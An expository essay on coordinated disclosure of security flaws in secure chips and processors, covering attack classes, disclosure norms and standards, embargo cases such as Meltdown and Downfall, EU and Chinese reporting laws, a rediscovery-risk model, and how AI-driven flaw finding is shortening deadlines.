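# Coordinated disclosure of hardware vulnerabilities in secure chips

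## Who finds flaws in chips and who is told first

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) is the practice of telling a vendor about a security flaw first and publishing it later, on a date the parties try to agree on. It developed around software, where the vendor can usually write and distribute a patch. People who break chips have adopted it, although some of the flaws they find have no patch. Their choices about whom to tell, and how much, also determine what everyone else can learn about which chips an attacker can break.

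A secure chip is designed to keep secrets, usually cryptographic keys, from someone who physically has the chip. Examples include the chip in a bank card, the secure element that can store payment keys in a phone, and the trusted platform module (TPM) that can protect a laptop's disk encryption key. In *Fault and side-channel attacks on memory*, Sergei Skorobogatov (2010) listed buyers outside banking, including car makers that want anti-theft protection and printer makers that want control over toner cartridges. These printer makers need to keep the chip's secrets from the customers who own it.

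### Three ways to attack a chip

All physical attacks require the attacker to get hold of the device and keep it for a while, according to ECRYPT-EU's *A brief survey of physical attacks* (2017). In *Introduction to Hardware Security*, Victor Lomne sorts these attacks by whether the attacker then observes, disturbs or invades the chip.

In a side-channel attack, the attacker recovers a secret by observing the chip's timing, power use or electromagnetic emissions. Power use can reveal a key because the current a chip draws varies slightly with the data it is processing, so an attacker can compare measurements from many runs to find which guess at the key fits best. The basic equipment is an oscilloscope and a resistor on the power line.

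Fault injection means disturbing a running chip to cause an error that an attacker can use. The chip may skip an instruction, accept a PIN it should have refused, or return a wrong cryptographic result that reveals the key when compared with the correct one. The equipment ranges from cheap voltage-disturbing circuits to laser workstations. *How Practical Are Fault Injection Attacks Really* lists voltage and clock disturbance as low-cost methods that need no sophisticated equipment. *Black-Box Laser Fault Injection*, which describes a laser attack on the ATECC508A secure memory chip, reports that researchers can find some flaws of this kind within a week, and that repeating an attack takes anywhere from a day with a laser to a few minutes with cheaper methods.

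In an invasive attack, the attacker opens the chip's package and reads or alters the circuits directly, for instance by placing needles on internal wires or cutting and adding connections. The attacker needs a probing station or a focused ion beam machine, which can remove and deposit material at microscopic scale. The boundary between the classes is not entirely sharp, since a laser fault attack also requires an opened package.

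Equipment prices help to show who can carry out which attacks. ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), a draft guide for evaluators from the European Union's cybersecurity agency, sorts tools into three price bands: up to €10,000, €10,000 to €200,000, and above €200,000. A simple oscilloscope and a voltage-glitching bench are in the lowest band, laser workstations and probing stations are in the middle one, and a high-end focused ion beam machine is in the highest. These are purchase prices, and an attacker may be able to hire or borrow a machine instead. ENISA says that university laboratories may offer access to the most expensive tools, but that the skill to use them is hard to find.

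### The finders and their paymasters

University groups live mostly on salaries and research grants, and their purpose is to publish. A broken chip becomes a conference paper and perhaps part of a doctorate. Kathleen Trimble-Noble, director of Intel's product security response team and bug bounty program, wrote in SC Magazine that the finders who seek recognition are often academics. They gain almost nothing from permanent silence, so they have little reason to accept secrecy without an end date. A delay harms them less, and the vendor may help confirm the result in return, which gives them good reason to accept CVD.

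Evaluation laboratories have nearly the opposite incentives. They work mainly under Common Criteria, the international standard for evaluating and certifying most high-security chips. The vendor states what the chip protects and against what kind of attacker, an accredited laboratory attacks the chip under contract, and a certification body decides whether to issue a certificate. The EUCC, the European Union's scheme based on Common Criteria, has applied since February 2025.

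The vendor normally pays for the evaluation and gives the laboratory access that outsiders don't get, such as confidential design information and special samples with some protections switched off. But the laboratory has little time. ENISA suggests about three person-months of testing for a new chip, while a doctoral student can spend years on one. A laboratory that finds a flaw tells the vendor and the certification body, and its contract usually bars it from telling anyone else. Discretion also helps the laboratory win further contracts. This arrangement benefits the public too, because a vendor that learns of a flaw before certification can still change the design before anyone buys the chip.

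Independent commercial laboratories, such as Lomne's firm NinjaLab, test products for clients. This work is confidential, but publishing an attack on a well-known chip helps a firm attract more clients, so the same engineers may have some findings they can publish and others they cannot. Other independents earn money from bug bounties, which are rewards that vendors pay for reports, often on condition that the finder follows CVD. Trimble-Noble warns that professional bounty hunters tend to argue for high severity ratings because the rating determines the payment. This is a plausible complaint, but it comes from a vendor, and vendors have an interest in low ratings.

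Vendors also employ their own attackers. In 2013 Janke and Laackmann of the chip maker Infineon gave a talk at a hacker congress, *25 Jahre Chipkartenangriffe* ("25 years of smartcard attacks"), and showed equipment used for such work, including a probing station that typically puts five needles on a chip at once. When a vendor's own team finds a flaw, the company can correct it in the next design without telling anyone. It could lose orders by discussing a flaw in a chip it still sells, though a talk about attacks in general may reassure buyers of its expertise.

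Governments find flaws as well, and some have reasons to use them rather than report them.

### Full disclosure, non-disclosure and the middle course

*The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017) describes disclosure as a process of repeatedly asking what to do about a known flaw and who else needs to know what, and when. The guide comes from CERT/CC, a coordination center at Carnegie Mellon University that has handled such cases since 1988. It distinguishes the finder, who discovers the flaw, from the reporter, who notifies the vendor, though one person often does both. A coordinator such as CERT/CC may step in when many vendors are involved or when the reporter and the vendor are in dispute.

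The three basic disclosure policies differ in who learns of a flaw and when. Under full disclosure, the finder publishes everything, sometimes without warning the vendor. Under non-disclosure, those who know of the flaw keep it secret, and a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids a party to pass on information, may require them to. Under coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD), an embargo separates the report from publication, and the parties keep the flaw from the public during that time while the vendor works on a fix.

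An old post on the Information Security News mailing list frames the dispute over disclosure as a graph of the danger from a flaw over time. The area under the curve is the total exposure, which everyone wants to keep small. Secrecy keeps the danger low for as long as the secret holds, while publication raises it immediately in the hope that a fix will bring it down sooner.

The cryptographer Bruce Schneier made the classic case for publishing in *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'*. He argues that secrecy works only if attackers cannot find flaws themselves and vendors will spend money fixing flaws nobody knows about, and that both assumptions are false. Because a flaw harms users much more than it harms the vendor, the vendor treats it as a public relations problem and acts when the publicity gets bad enough. By his account, companies ignored private reports,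 then dismissed announcements without details as "theoretical", and began to fix flaws only when researchers published in full. Schneier accepts the head start that CVD gives the vendor, but thinks it works only while the finder can threaten to publish.

*Attackers, vuln finders, and exploits* (2007), a blog post by a Microsoft engineer, replies that some vendors may once have needed shaming, but that things have changed and publishing now mostly helps attackers. However, if vendors behave better because researchers might publish, their better behavior doesn't show that the threat of publication is no longer needed.

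ENISA's guide to scoring attacks on chips gives a more exact picture of what an attacker gains from publication. The guide scores an attack in two parts. Identification is the effort of working out the attack and demonstrating it once, and exploitation is the effort of repeating it on another chip from written instructions. The guide assumes that a different person repeats the attack. That person may need much less skill and time, since the instructions already specify when and where to disturb the chip. If every chip of a type holds the same master key and the first attacker has extracted it, exploitation scores zero.

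The case for non-disclosure is strongest where an attack is hard to find and easy to repeat. ENISA assumes full sharing among attackers but calls this a worst case, because rival criminal groups may well keep a profitable attack to themselves. A published paper reaches all of them. But secrecy cannot stop a second finder from doing the same work, and it leaves buyers unable to judge what they are buying. It is also hard to check how well secrecy works. CERT/CC's *Disclosure Choices* points out that data on the outcomes of non-disclosure are hard to come by, since the flaws are hidden by definition.

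CERT/CC also describes two intermediate forms of disclosure. In private disclosure, the vendor warns only its customers. In limited disclosure, the public learns that the flaw exists and what to do about it, but not how to exploit it. Private disclosure is often impractical for widely used software, because the vendor cannot reach everyone who runs it. It probably suits secure chips better, at least where the direct customers are a modest number of card and device makers, though cardholders may then never hear of the flaw.

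### What the standards ask of vendors

Two international standards describe how a vendor should handle vulnerabilities. ISO/IEC 29147 (ISO, 2018) covers receiving reports from outsiders and publishing advice and fixes. ISO/IEC 30111 (ISO, 2019) covers the vendor's internal work between those two steps.

ISO/IEC 29147 applies to vendors who choose to practice disclosure and does not by itself oblige any vendor to do so. A vendor that follows it needs a working way to receive reports and a public policy that gives at least a preferred means of contact. The standard's recommendations include secure communication and credit for the finder. The text that European standards bodies adopted (ISO, 2020) lists a disclosure timeline as an optional part of the policy, so a vendor can follow the standard without telling finders how long it expects them to wait.

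The same ISO text covers only reports that arrive from outside, not findings from organized assurance and evaluation work, and it refers to Common Criteria as a separate kind of standard. This matters a good deal for chips, because the main international standard on disclosure appears not to cover what an evaluation laboratory finds under contract.

ISO/IEC 30111 covers flaws found by anyone, including the vendor's own testers. The vendor must keep an internal policy for handling them. According to ISO, the policy should name the departments responsible, include safeguards against early disclosure and set a target schedule for fixes. A product security incident response team, or PSIRT, is the single point of contact for finders and other companies. The stages of the process are receiving the report, verifying the flaw, developing a remedy, releasing it and following up.

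ISO is revising both standards. It confirmed ISO/IEC 29147 in 2024 but has since marked it for revision, and the comment period on the working draft of a new ISO/IEC 30111 closed in February 2026. The current scope of ISO/IEC 29147 mentions only vendors, but the proposed successor's scope would extend to "anyone who practices vulnerability disclosure", which could include finders and coordinators.

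### Why hardware is harder

Hardware flaws were long rare enough that few people asked whether they needed different treatment. That changed in January 2018 with Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in the way most modern processors work ahead on instructions they may not need. Malicious software could exploit these flaws to infer data it was not allowed to read. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Improving Hardware Component Vulnerability Disclosure*, written in the aftermath, records what the industry learned.

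The Center compared Spectre and Meltdown with Heartbleed, a flaw in a widely used encryption library that became public in 2014. Heartbleed was easy to exploit and fairly simple to fix, since developers only had to update the library and pass it on. Spectre and Meltdown were hard to exploit and very hard to fix, because remedies could require changes to the processor's microcode (the low-level instructions inside it), the operating system and other system software. A processor maker usually cannot send updates directly to the people who use its chips, so microcode updates went through the companies that assemble computers, and sometimes through operating system vendors or cloud providers. Each had to test the change on its own products first.

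When many products use the same chip, many companies therefore need to know about a flaw in it before the public does. The Center wanted to limit early notice to those needed to develop, test and deploy the fix, and it would not routinely include governments. Its estimate that about one in ten reported flaws concerned hardware is now only of historical interest. The estimate came from a few months of records from around the start of 2019 in a public US database that did not label flaws as hardware or software and could not include flaws that finders had kept quiet.

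Spectre and Meltdown had software remedies, but a flaw in a secure chip may lie in the silicon, where no update can fix it and the chip has to be replaced. ENISA puts the normal life of a generation of smartcards at about three to five years, far longer than the 90 days that, according to Trimble-Noble, many researchers expect to wait before publishing a software flaw.

The Center argued that disclosing a flaw with no available remedy may offer little value while raising the risk of attack. That is often true for a cardholder, but less true for a bank or government ordering its next million cards. If told about the flaw, it can choose another chip, replace its keys or add checks elsewhere in the system. Schneier's argument that people need information to decide what to buy holds even where his argument that disclosure forces vendors to release patches does not.

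The need for physical access also affects whether an attack is worthwhile, depending on what the chip protects. ENISA gives two examples. If a card holds only its own keys, and the operator cancels them within days of a reported loss, an attack that takes a week is useless to a thief. If the card holds keys that the whole system shares, an attack can be worth a year's work, because canceling one card doesn't help. If the attacker owns the device, as with the toner cartridge, nobody reports a loss and the attacker can take as long as necessary.

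## How an embargo is set, kept and broken

An embargo begins when a finder sends the vendor a technical description of a flaw and a planned publication date. Often nobody signs an agreement, and the embargo lasts only as long as everyone involved thinks secrecy is worthwhile. The disclosure of a flaw named LeftoverLocals is a useful example because the finders had to deal with seven makers of graphics processors (GPUs), some of which barely answered.

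### From first report to release

*LeftoverLocals* (Sorensen and Khlaaf, 2024) showed that some GPUs did not clear a small, fast memory area between programs, so one program could read data left by another on the same machine. On one AMD card, an attacker could collect about 181 MB for each question put to a chatbot running on it, enough to reconstruct the chatbot's answer. The attack needed no special privileges and was within reach of amateur programmers, which was a good reason to warn the vendors first.

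The two researchers worked at the security firm Trail of Bits and went through the coordinator CERT/CC. According to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, its analysts first try to verify a report. They may turn down a valid one because the flaw is minor or the staff are busy. If they accept it, they contact the vendor and plan to publish 45 days after their first attempt at contact, unless they negotiate another date. Because the 45 days start with the attempt, a vendor gains no time by not replying. Apple replied about LeftoverLocals on January 13, 2024, three days before publication, and Intel did not reply.

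Each vendor then tries to reproduce the flaw on its own products. This also helps establish which products are affected, since finders can test only the hardware they can obtain. Sorensen and Khlaaf saw no leak on the Imagination GPUs they tested, but Google later confirmed that some Imagination GPUs had the flaw. Nvidia and Arm reported that their GPUs did not.

The parties also have to agree on a date, and they often move it. The LeftoverLocals embargo ran to 125 days, nearly three times CERT/CC's default, and some vendors still had no complete fix when it ended. Imagination had released a fix in December. Qualcomm had patched some devices, and Apple had fixed its newest processors but apparently not a slightly older laptop that the researchers retested. AMD was still investigating possible fixes. The researchers published anyway, with a workaround that required programmers to change every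 GPU program that used the affected memory. Sorensen and Khlaaf admitted that many users would find this difficult.

### Default periods

CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* sets a 45-day embargo, whether or not a patch exists. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in widely used products, including other companies', has long been the best-known user of a 90-day deadline. Under its *90+30 policy*, a vendor that released a patch within the 90 days got another 30 days for users to install it before Project Zero published the details.

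Project Zero dropped the extra 30 days in November 2026. In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) announced a single countdown from report to publication, which will get shorter in two steps. Three days later, Anthropic, an AI company whose models now find many flaws, announced a similar change in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026).

| Who publishes | Days from report to publication | Exceptions |
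|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 | Active exploitation, very serious or trivial threats, changes to a standard |
| Project Zero, since November 2026 | 90 | Active exploitation, details already public, vendor's request; rare extensions |
| Project Zero, from February 2027 | 60 | The same |
| Project Zero, from January 2028 | 30 | The same |
| Anthropic, from January 2027 | 30 for high and critical severity, 45 for the rest (90 before) | Active exploitation (7 days), fixes that are hard to deploy or need a new specification |

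Large chip makers tend to negotiate dates case by case. Intel releases many of its fixes in scheduled bundles, so a fix that misses one bundle may wait months for the next.

Project Zero adopted deadlines because its researchers had let vendors set the disclosure date for more than a decade, and many fixes took over six months while some never came (Project Zero, 2019). Figures in that source, a policy FAQ last updated in July 2025, suggest that deadlines work, at least for the products the team usually studies. Of 1,927 flaws reported since February 2015, vendors fixed 1,629 (about 85%) within 90 days. Google had extended the deadline in only 10 of 2,103 cases.

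### What happened with real chips

The longest of those ten extensions was for Meltdown and Spectre. Project Zero reported them to Intel, AMD and Arm on June 1, 2017, and the parties eventually agreed to publish on January 9, 2018.

The embargo on Meltdown and Spectre ended six days early. Linux developers work in public, and by late 2017 they were rushing through a large change to how the kernel separates its memory from that of ordinary programs. The change slowed computers down and came with little explanation, so outsiders began to guess at the reason. An AMD engineer then wrote in a public message that AMD's processors did not need the change, and mentioned the kind of speculative memory access that they did not allow. The Register reported the story on January 2, 2018, and Google published the next day, 216 days after the flaws were first reported to the chipmakers. Even after seven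 months of preparation, Intel soon had to tell customers to stop installing some of its first microcode updates because they made machines reboot.

The embargo on Downfall lasted longer and held. Daniel Moghimi, then at the University of California, San Diego, found that several generations of Intel processors could leak data from one program to another through internal registers. He told Intel in August 2022, and the flaw became public in August 2023 along with new microcode. Intel said the fix could slow some workloads by as much as half, which helps explain why the company wanted time to work on it. During that year, buyers chose processors without knowing about the flaw or the slowdown.

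These cases are famous, so they may not be typical. In *Vulnerability, Where Art Thou* (2024), Klischies, Mackensen and Moonsamy assembled records on 3,676 flaws in 437 Android phone chipset models. For flaws that outsiders had reported, they measured the time until the chip maker sent phone makers a patch or published the flaw. Samsung did so within 90 days for 46.9% of these flaws and Qualcomm for 19.9%. Samsung took 185 days to reach 95% of them, and Qualcomm took 348. Severe flaws did not get noticeably faster treatment. MediaTek and Unisoc, the other two large makers, did not publish the dates needed to measure their response times.

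These were mostly flaws in firmware and drivers, which a vendor can patch. The count also stops when the patch reaches the phone maker, which still has to test it and send it to customers. The gap between Qualcomm's 20% and Project Zero's 85% shows that 90 days is a poor guide to how long a chip fix takes. It doesn't prove that enforced deadlines make vendors faster, because browsers and operating systems are easier to update than phone chips. Klischies and colleagues also found that 93% of the flaws in an average chipset came from earlier generations, so owners of older phones are affected too.

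### Why Linux offers a memorandum

The Meltdown embargo went badly for the people who had to write much of the fix. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux maintainer, later complained that Intel had told each Linux distributor separately and had not let them talk to each other. Chip makers usually control secrets with non-disclosure agreements (NDAs), and separate NDAs tend to keep the companies that sign them from talking to each other.

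Linux now has its own procedure, described in the kernel documentation's *Embargoed hardware issues*. A small hardware security team receives reports by encrypted email. The first message should describe the problem and list the hardware known to be affected. The team sets up an encrypted mailing list for the incident and proposes a few developers who know the relevant code. The reporting party should name everyone else it has told or plans to tell, so that developers can talk to their counterparts at other companies. If the developers want to bring in another expert, the reporting party has five working days to object and is taken to agree if it does not.

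The developers write and review patches much as they normally would, except in a private repository. They may not use shared equipment such as an employer's build servers, where colleagues might notice the work. On the agreed day, everyone gets the fixes at once, with no advance copies for favored customers.

The Linux kernel hardware security team is not a formal body and cannot legally enter into contracts, so it cannot sign an NDA. Instead, developers pledge confidentiality under a memorandum of understanding. Anyone who breaks the pledge loses access to the current case and to future ones. The Linux kernel documentation calls this a highly effective deterrent, and it may well deter people whose careers depend on their standing among kernel developers. However, the memorandum gives a chip maker no one to sue, and developers may still be bound by NDAs that their employers have signed.

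In LWN's *Comments on "Improving the handling of embargoed hardware-security bugs"* (2018), readers of the Linux news site raised further objections to how chip makers ran embargoes. One found it absurd for a vendor to expect developers to take on legal liability to fix the vendor's own mistake. Another pointed out that the first vendor to hear of a flaw could patent the fixes, which would hurt a small competitor without a patent-sharing deal. A third asked whether a company is liable if it keeps selling a chip it knows is defective.

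The Linux kernel project asks the parties to keep embargoes only as long as needed to develop and test a fix, and not to extend them to suit a conference talk. The kernel changes every day, so developers have to keep rewriting patches they cannot yet release.

### A day's notice

In March 2018, two months after Meltdown, the small Israeli firm CTS Labs announced 13 flaws in AMD processors and chipsets, about a day after telling AMD. Several were in AMD's secure processor, a security chip built into the main one to guard keys and check the software that starts the machine. CTS Labs kept the technical details from the public but had prepared a website and a video. It said in a disclaimer that it might have a financial interest in the companies it wrote about. On the day of the announcement, the short seller Viceroy Research published a report arguing that AMD's shares were worthless.

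The security community reacted mostly with anger. Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, thought the announcement looked more like stock manipulation than a security advisory. Critics also noted that the flaws were less alarming than the publicity suggested, because an attacker needed administrator rights to use them. But the flaws were real, as Trail of Bits had found when it was paid to check them before the announcement. AMD confirmed them about a week after the announcement and promised firmware updates.

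CTS Labs' chief technology officer defended the short notice. Under the usual practice, he argued, customers know nothing for months while the vendor decides whether to tell them. He wanted finders to tell the vendor and the public about a flaw on the same day, but publish the details only once there was a fix.

Project Zero has since adopted a milder form of the same idea. Willis (2025) announced that the team would name the vendor, the product and the date the deadline expires within about a week of reporting a flaw. Unlike CTS Labs, Project Zero tells the public nothing about the nature of the flaw and still gives the vendor 90 days. But it evidently agrees that complete silence has drawbacks. One purpose of the early notice is to alert companies further down the supply chain that a fix is coming and that they will have to pass it on.

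### Who must be told by law

Intel did not tell US authorities about Meltdown and Spectre until the news was public. In the European Union and China, vendors now have less freedom to decide when to tell the authorities.

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers hardware and software with a data connection, including components sold separately. Its reporting duties have applied since September 2026. They cover severe security incidents and, as *Vulnerability Coordination Under the Cyber Resilience Act* (Ruohonen and Timmers, 2024) stresses, flaws that attackers are already using. A vendor that learns of such an attack must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours. A final report is due 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available. The notices go to a national computer security incident response team (CSIRT) and to ENISA. The vendor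 must also inform affected users, and the CSIRT may do so if the vendor doesn't in time.

A flaw that only its finder and the vendor know about can stay under embargo without any report to the authorities. Good-faith research does not count as exploitation. If attackers start using the flaw, the vendor has to act quickly, but most private policies already make an exception for that.

Secure chips may seldom trigger these duties. The Act requires "reliable evidence" of exploitation, and Ruohonen and Timmers ask whose evidence that would be, since vendors may underreport if they alone judge it. Someone who attacks a chip on a home workbench leaves little evidence. The definition also requires the attacker to have acted without the system owner's permission. On a plain reading, this excludes owners who break chips in their own devices, such as a printer owner who wants to use cheaper toner.

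The CSIRT that receives a notice normally passes it on to its counterparts in every EU country where the product is on sale. Some companies and governments feared that secrets would leak, so the Act allows delays in exceptional circumstances. Ruohonen and Timmers worried that the exceptions were loose enough to cover most cases. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/881* (2026) has since defined them more precisely. A CSIRT may hold back a notice if the risk of passing it on outweighs the benefit and restrictions on further sharing would not be enough. This may apply when the vendor expects to have a patch shortly, when the notice alone would let an unskilled attacker build an exploit, or when the CSIRT is acting as go-between in a coordinated disclosure. In the last case, the Act allows the CSIRT to wait until the parties consent. A CSIRT can also withhold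 a notice from a counterpart whose own systems are not secure. ENISA sees everything, with narrow exceptions.

China's rules, in force since September 2021, go much further. A vendor must report a flaw in its products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning of it, whether or not anyone has exploited it. Finders may publish details before the vendor has a fix only if they have agreed this with the vendor and reported to the authorities. They may not give unpublished details to foreign organizations or individuals other than the product's vendor.

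These rules complicate embargoes that involve several vendors. A researcher in China who finds a flaw in an American processor is allowed to tell its maker, but apparently not a foreign coordinator such as CERT/CC. If an American chip maker warns a Chinese computer maker in advance, as Intel did before Meltdown became public, the computer maker would now probably have to tell the ministry within two days. Analysts at the Atlantic Council argued in 2023 that such reports also reach the Ministry of State Security, an intelligence agency that conducts hacking operations. A chip maker that accepts their argument has to choose between leaving Chinese customers unprepared and possibly revealing an unfixed flaw to a foreign intelligence service.

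### The cost of waiting

The main risk of an embargo is that someone else finds the flaw before the public knows about it. If others find it at an average rate of λ times a year, the chance that someone does so within T years is 1 − e^(−λT). For an illustrative λ of 0.1, the chance is about 2.4% in 90 days, 5.7% in the 216 days that Meltdown and Spectre stayed under embargo, and 9.5% in a year.

A rate of 0.1 was reasonable for software before AI tools became good at finding flaws. In 2017 the RAND Corporation estimated that outsiders find about 5.7% of privately held flaws within a year, a rate of roughly 0.06. For a different set of flaws, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris put the figure at 15% to 20%, a rate of roughly 0.16 to 0.22. There is no comparable estimate for secure chips.

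To decide whether to wait, the parties must compare this risk with what a fix would achieve. Suppose that 90 days have passed and the fix is still 275 days away. Let s be the share of devices that the fix will protect, and m the share whose owners could protect themselves if they heard about the flaw today, for example by switching off a feature. Publishing now protects m, while waiting protects s if nobody else finds the flaw first. At λ = 0.1 the chance of that is about 93%, so waiting is better if 0.93 × s is greater than m. If the fix will reach 60% of devices and the owners of only 10% could protect themselves, the parties should clearly wait. If the fix will reach 10% of devices, because phone makers have stopped updating the rest, and the owners of 15% could act on a warning, the parties should publish. At this rate of rediscovery, the answer depends almost entirely on s and m. If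 no fix is coming, s is zero, and this calculation gives no reason to delay for the sake of chips already sold.

The model overstates the harm of waiting in one respect, because it treats every second finder as an attacker who reaches all the devices. Many second finders are researchers who also report the flaw. Even a hostile finder may save it for a few valuable targets, as an LWN commenter pointed out.

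In other respects the model underestimates the risk that the secret gets out. It assumes that finders work independently and at a steady rate, but researchers read the same papers and tend to follow the same leads. Processors had contained Meltdown for many years before three teams reported it independently within months of each other. The model also leaves out leaks, which is how the Meltdown embargo ended. Project Zero generally refuses to share its reports with third parties, partly because it has seen that sharing makes leaks more likely and patches slower. Leaks can be included by adding a second rate to λ. If fifty organizations know about a flaw and each has a 1% chance a year of leaking it, the combined rate rises from 0.1 to about 0.6, and the chance that the secret gets out within 275 days rises from 7% to 36%. The fifty and the 1% are invented, but the example suggests that the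 number of people told can matter more than the length of the embargo.

### What AI changes

Project Zero and Anthropic both gave AI as the reason for their shorter deadlines. Anthropic reports that it increasingly sees different parties find the same flaw. Silvanovich writes that her team now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year, and that attackers can work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately. This is why Project Zero no longer withholds details for 30 days after a fix.

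Under the formula, if λ has tripled, a 30-day deadline carries the same risk of rediscovery as a 90-day deadline did before. If λ has risen tenfold, to 1, the chance of rediscovery is 22% in 90 days and 63% in a year, so a year-long embargo like Downfall's would be more likely to fail than hold.

Some evidence suggests that λ has risen for software and firmware. According to The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026), Google's firmware security team used AI in May 2026 to find a serious flaw in EDK II, the open-source code on which most computer makers base their startup firmware. An attacker on the same network could use it to run code before the operating system loaded, and Google's researchers used it to get past Secure Boot, the check that is supposed to block unapproved software. An unreleased Anthropic model found the same flaw in early September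 from the source code alone. The flaw had been there since 2008, yet two companies found it about four months apart. One case can't establish a rate, but this is what one would expect if many searchers had acquired similar tools at the same time.

The maintainers published an advisory on October 22, at least 144 days after Google's discovery. The corrected code is available, but computer makers have to build it into firmware for each model, and Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) warns that this could take months. AI therefore shortened the search but did little to speed up the slowest part of the repair.

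AI may also make partial secrecy less useful. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, relayed computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy's account that his AI agents could find a flaw before a public patch existed, even when he knew only roughly what it was about. Project Zero used to argue that naming a product with an unfixed flaw gives attackers nothing useful, since all complex software has flaws. That argument is still fair for a phone's operating system, but weaker for small firmware that an agent can read in full. Some of what agents find may not be secret anyway. Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel security issues*, reported that people were already publicly discussing a third of the flaws the model found.

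The evidence on whether vendors can keep up is fairly encouraging. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense* (Mosk, 2026) studied large US firms, including Nvidia, Apple and Broadcom, that got early access to an Anthropic model in spring 2026. Compared with Chinese technology firms, they more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two thirds, but the number exploited did not change, apparently because attackers hadn't found the extra flaws. Mosk could not see whether users had installed the fixes, and the Chinese firms work under China's disclosure rules, which may affect what they publish.

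Chip makers may still be unable to meet a 30-day deadline. Qualcomm sent out patches for only a fifth of reported flaws within 90 days. The vendors Silvanovich consulted warned that some companies might stop trying to meet a deadline they considered hopeless. She promises that Project Zero will still make rare exceptions, as it did for Spectre and Meltdown. Anthropic will negotiate when a fix is hard to deploy. If the default falls to 30 days and chip fixes still take most of a year, either these exceptions will have to become routine for hardware or finders will often publish before there is a fix.

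The EDK II flaw was in firmware, and public examples of AI finding a flaw in silicon are much rarer. Axel York Poschmann argued in TechRadar in August 2026 (*AI is changing security testing, but not all vulnerabilities are created equal*) that hardware flaws still require specialist expertise. This is plausible for fault injection and invasive attacks, where someone has to prepare the chip and operate the equipment, but less convincing for flaws like Downfall, which a researcher can look for by running code on an ordinary computer. There are probably more flaws of that kind to find. Kovacs (2026) reported in *New Spectre v2 Variant Exposes Intel, AMD, Arm CPUs to Data Leaks* that the research group VUSec disclosed another Spectre attack in September 2026, more than eight years after the first. AI agents can write and run tests for such flaws in large numbers, so embargoes on processor flaws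 may become hard to keep well before embargoes on laboratory attacks do.

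## What evaluation laboratories may not say

Unlike most embargoes, an evaluation laboratory's duty of confidentiality has no planned end date, and its engineers normally never publish what they find. They attack a chip using the vendor's own design files, so they may know better than anyone else outside the company how to break it.

### From the vendor's files to the public report

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024) sets the rules of the EUCC, which govern the procedure once the vendor has hired a laboratory. The vendor must give the laboratory and the certification body all the information they need, including source code where necessary. It also supplies a security target, which states what the chip protects, against which threats, and which parts of the product the security claim covers.

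The laboratory checks the design files, repeats some of the vendor's tests and then tries to break the chip. It records its findings, verdicts and reasons in an evaluation technical report, which the certification body reviews. If neither the laboratory nor the certification body objects, the certification body issues a certificate and a much shorter public document, the certification report.

Besides the chip, a bank card needs an operating system and a payment application, which often come from other companies. In the EUCC, a product that builds on an already certified one is called a composite product. The laboratory that tested the chip sends the laboratory testing the card a special version of its technical report with the results it needs, so the second laboratory doesn't repeat the attacks on the bare chip. The laboratories can share detailed attack results this way, but both have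 to keep them secret.

| Document | Writer | Contents | Readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design files | Vendor | Chip design, source code where needed, the vendor's own tests | Laboratory, certification body |
| Full security target | Vendor | Security claims with proprietary detail | Laboratory, certification body |
| Public security target | Vendor | The same claims without the proprietary detail | Anyone |
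| Evaluation technical report | Laboratory | Findings, verdicts and reasons | Certification body, usually the vendor |
| Technical report for composite products | Laboratory | What the next evaluation needs to know about the chip | Those evaluating and certifying the composite product |
| User guidance and error lists | Vendor | How to program the chip securely, known faults | The vendor's customers |
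| Certification report | Certification body | Scope, assurance level, summary of the testing | Anyone |

The vendor may cut design details from the public security target, but not the threats, security objectives or security requirements. The public can therefore read all of the vendor's claims, but very little about how the laboratory tested them.

### A published report

*Certification Report EUCC-3087-2026-04-0004* (2026), from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), is typical of what the public gets. BSI certified an Infineon smartcard chip in April 2026 after tests by the laboratory TÜV Informationstechnik. The certificate is at the strongest of the five levels of vulnerability analysis and is valid until April 2031.

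Much of the 32-page report identifies the product, down to the version numbers of its software libraries. BSI lists the types of functional test, which check that the security functions work as described. It says TÜV used both Infineon's test equipment and its own for the attacks. BSI reports the outcome of the attacks in half a sentence: "no attack scenario with the attack potential high was actually successful."

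BSI's statement is weaker than it seems. Under ENISA's guide for scoring attacks, which BSI applied, an attack gets points for the time, skill, equipment, samples and inside knowledge it requires. At this level, the chip fails if an attack works and scores less than 31 points. BSI's statement would therefore be true whether every attack had failed or TÜV's engineers had extracted a key by a method that scored 31 or more. In Common Criteria, a weakness that only an attacker stronger than the certificate covers could exploit is called a residual vulnerability. A reader can't tell whether TÜV found any, or how close the best attack came to the threshold.

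BSI doesn't say which attacks TÜV tried, how many working days they took, what equipment they required or how many chips they used up. Infineon's libraries contain countermeasures against power analysis and fault injection, so TÜV presumably tested those. TÜV's evaluators worked from a catalogue, *Attack Methods for Smartcards and Similar Devices*, which BSI lists as confidential. A guide to how much security remains after part of a key has leaked is also confidential, as are the technical reports, the full security target and seven audits of Infineon and supplier sites.

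BSI is much more open about cryptography. A table of 17 functions shows which ones offer less than 120 bits of security in general use, including the old triple-DES cipher. Publishing this does the vendor little harm, since nearly all the algorithms are public and anyone could work out how secure they are.

The certificate also comes with conditions. The chip implements some protections only in part, and the customer's software has to complete them by following Infineon's security guidelines. Customers download personalized copies over a secure connection. An outsider who examines a finished card can't read the guidelines, and so can't check whether the card maker followed them.

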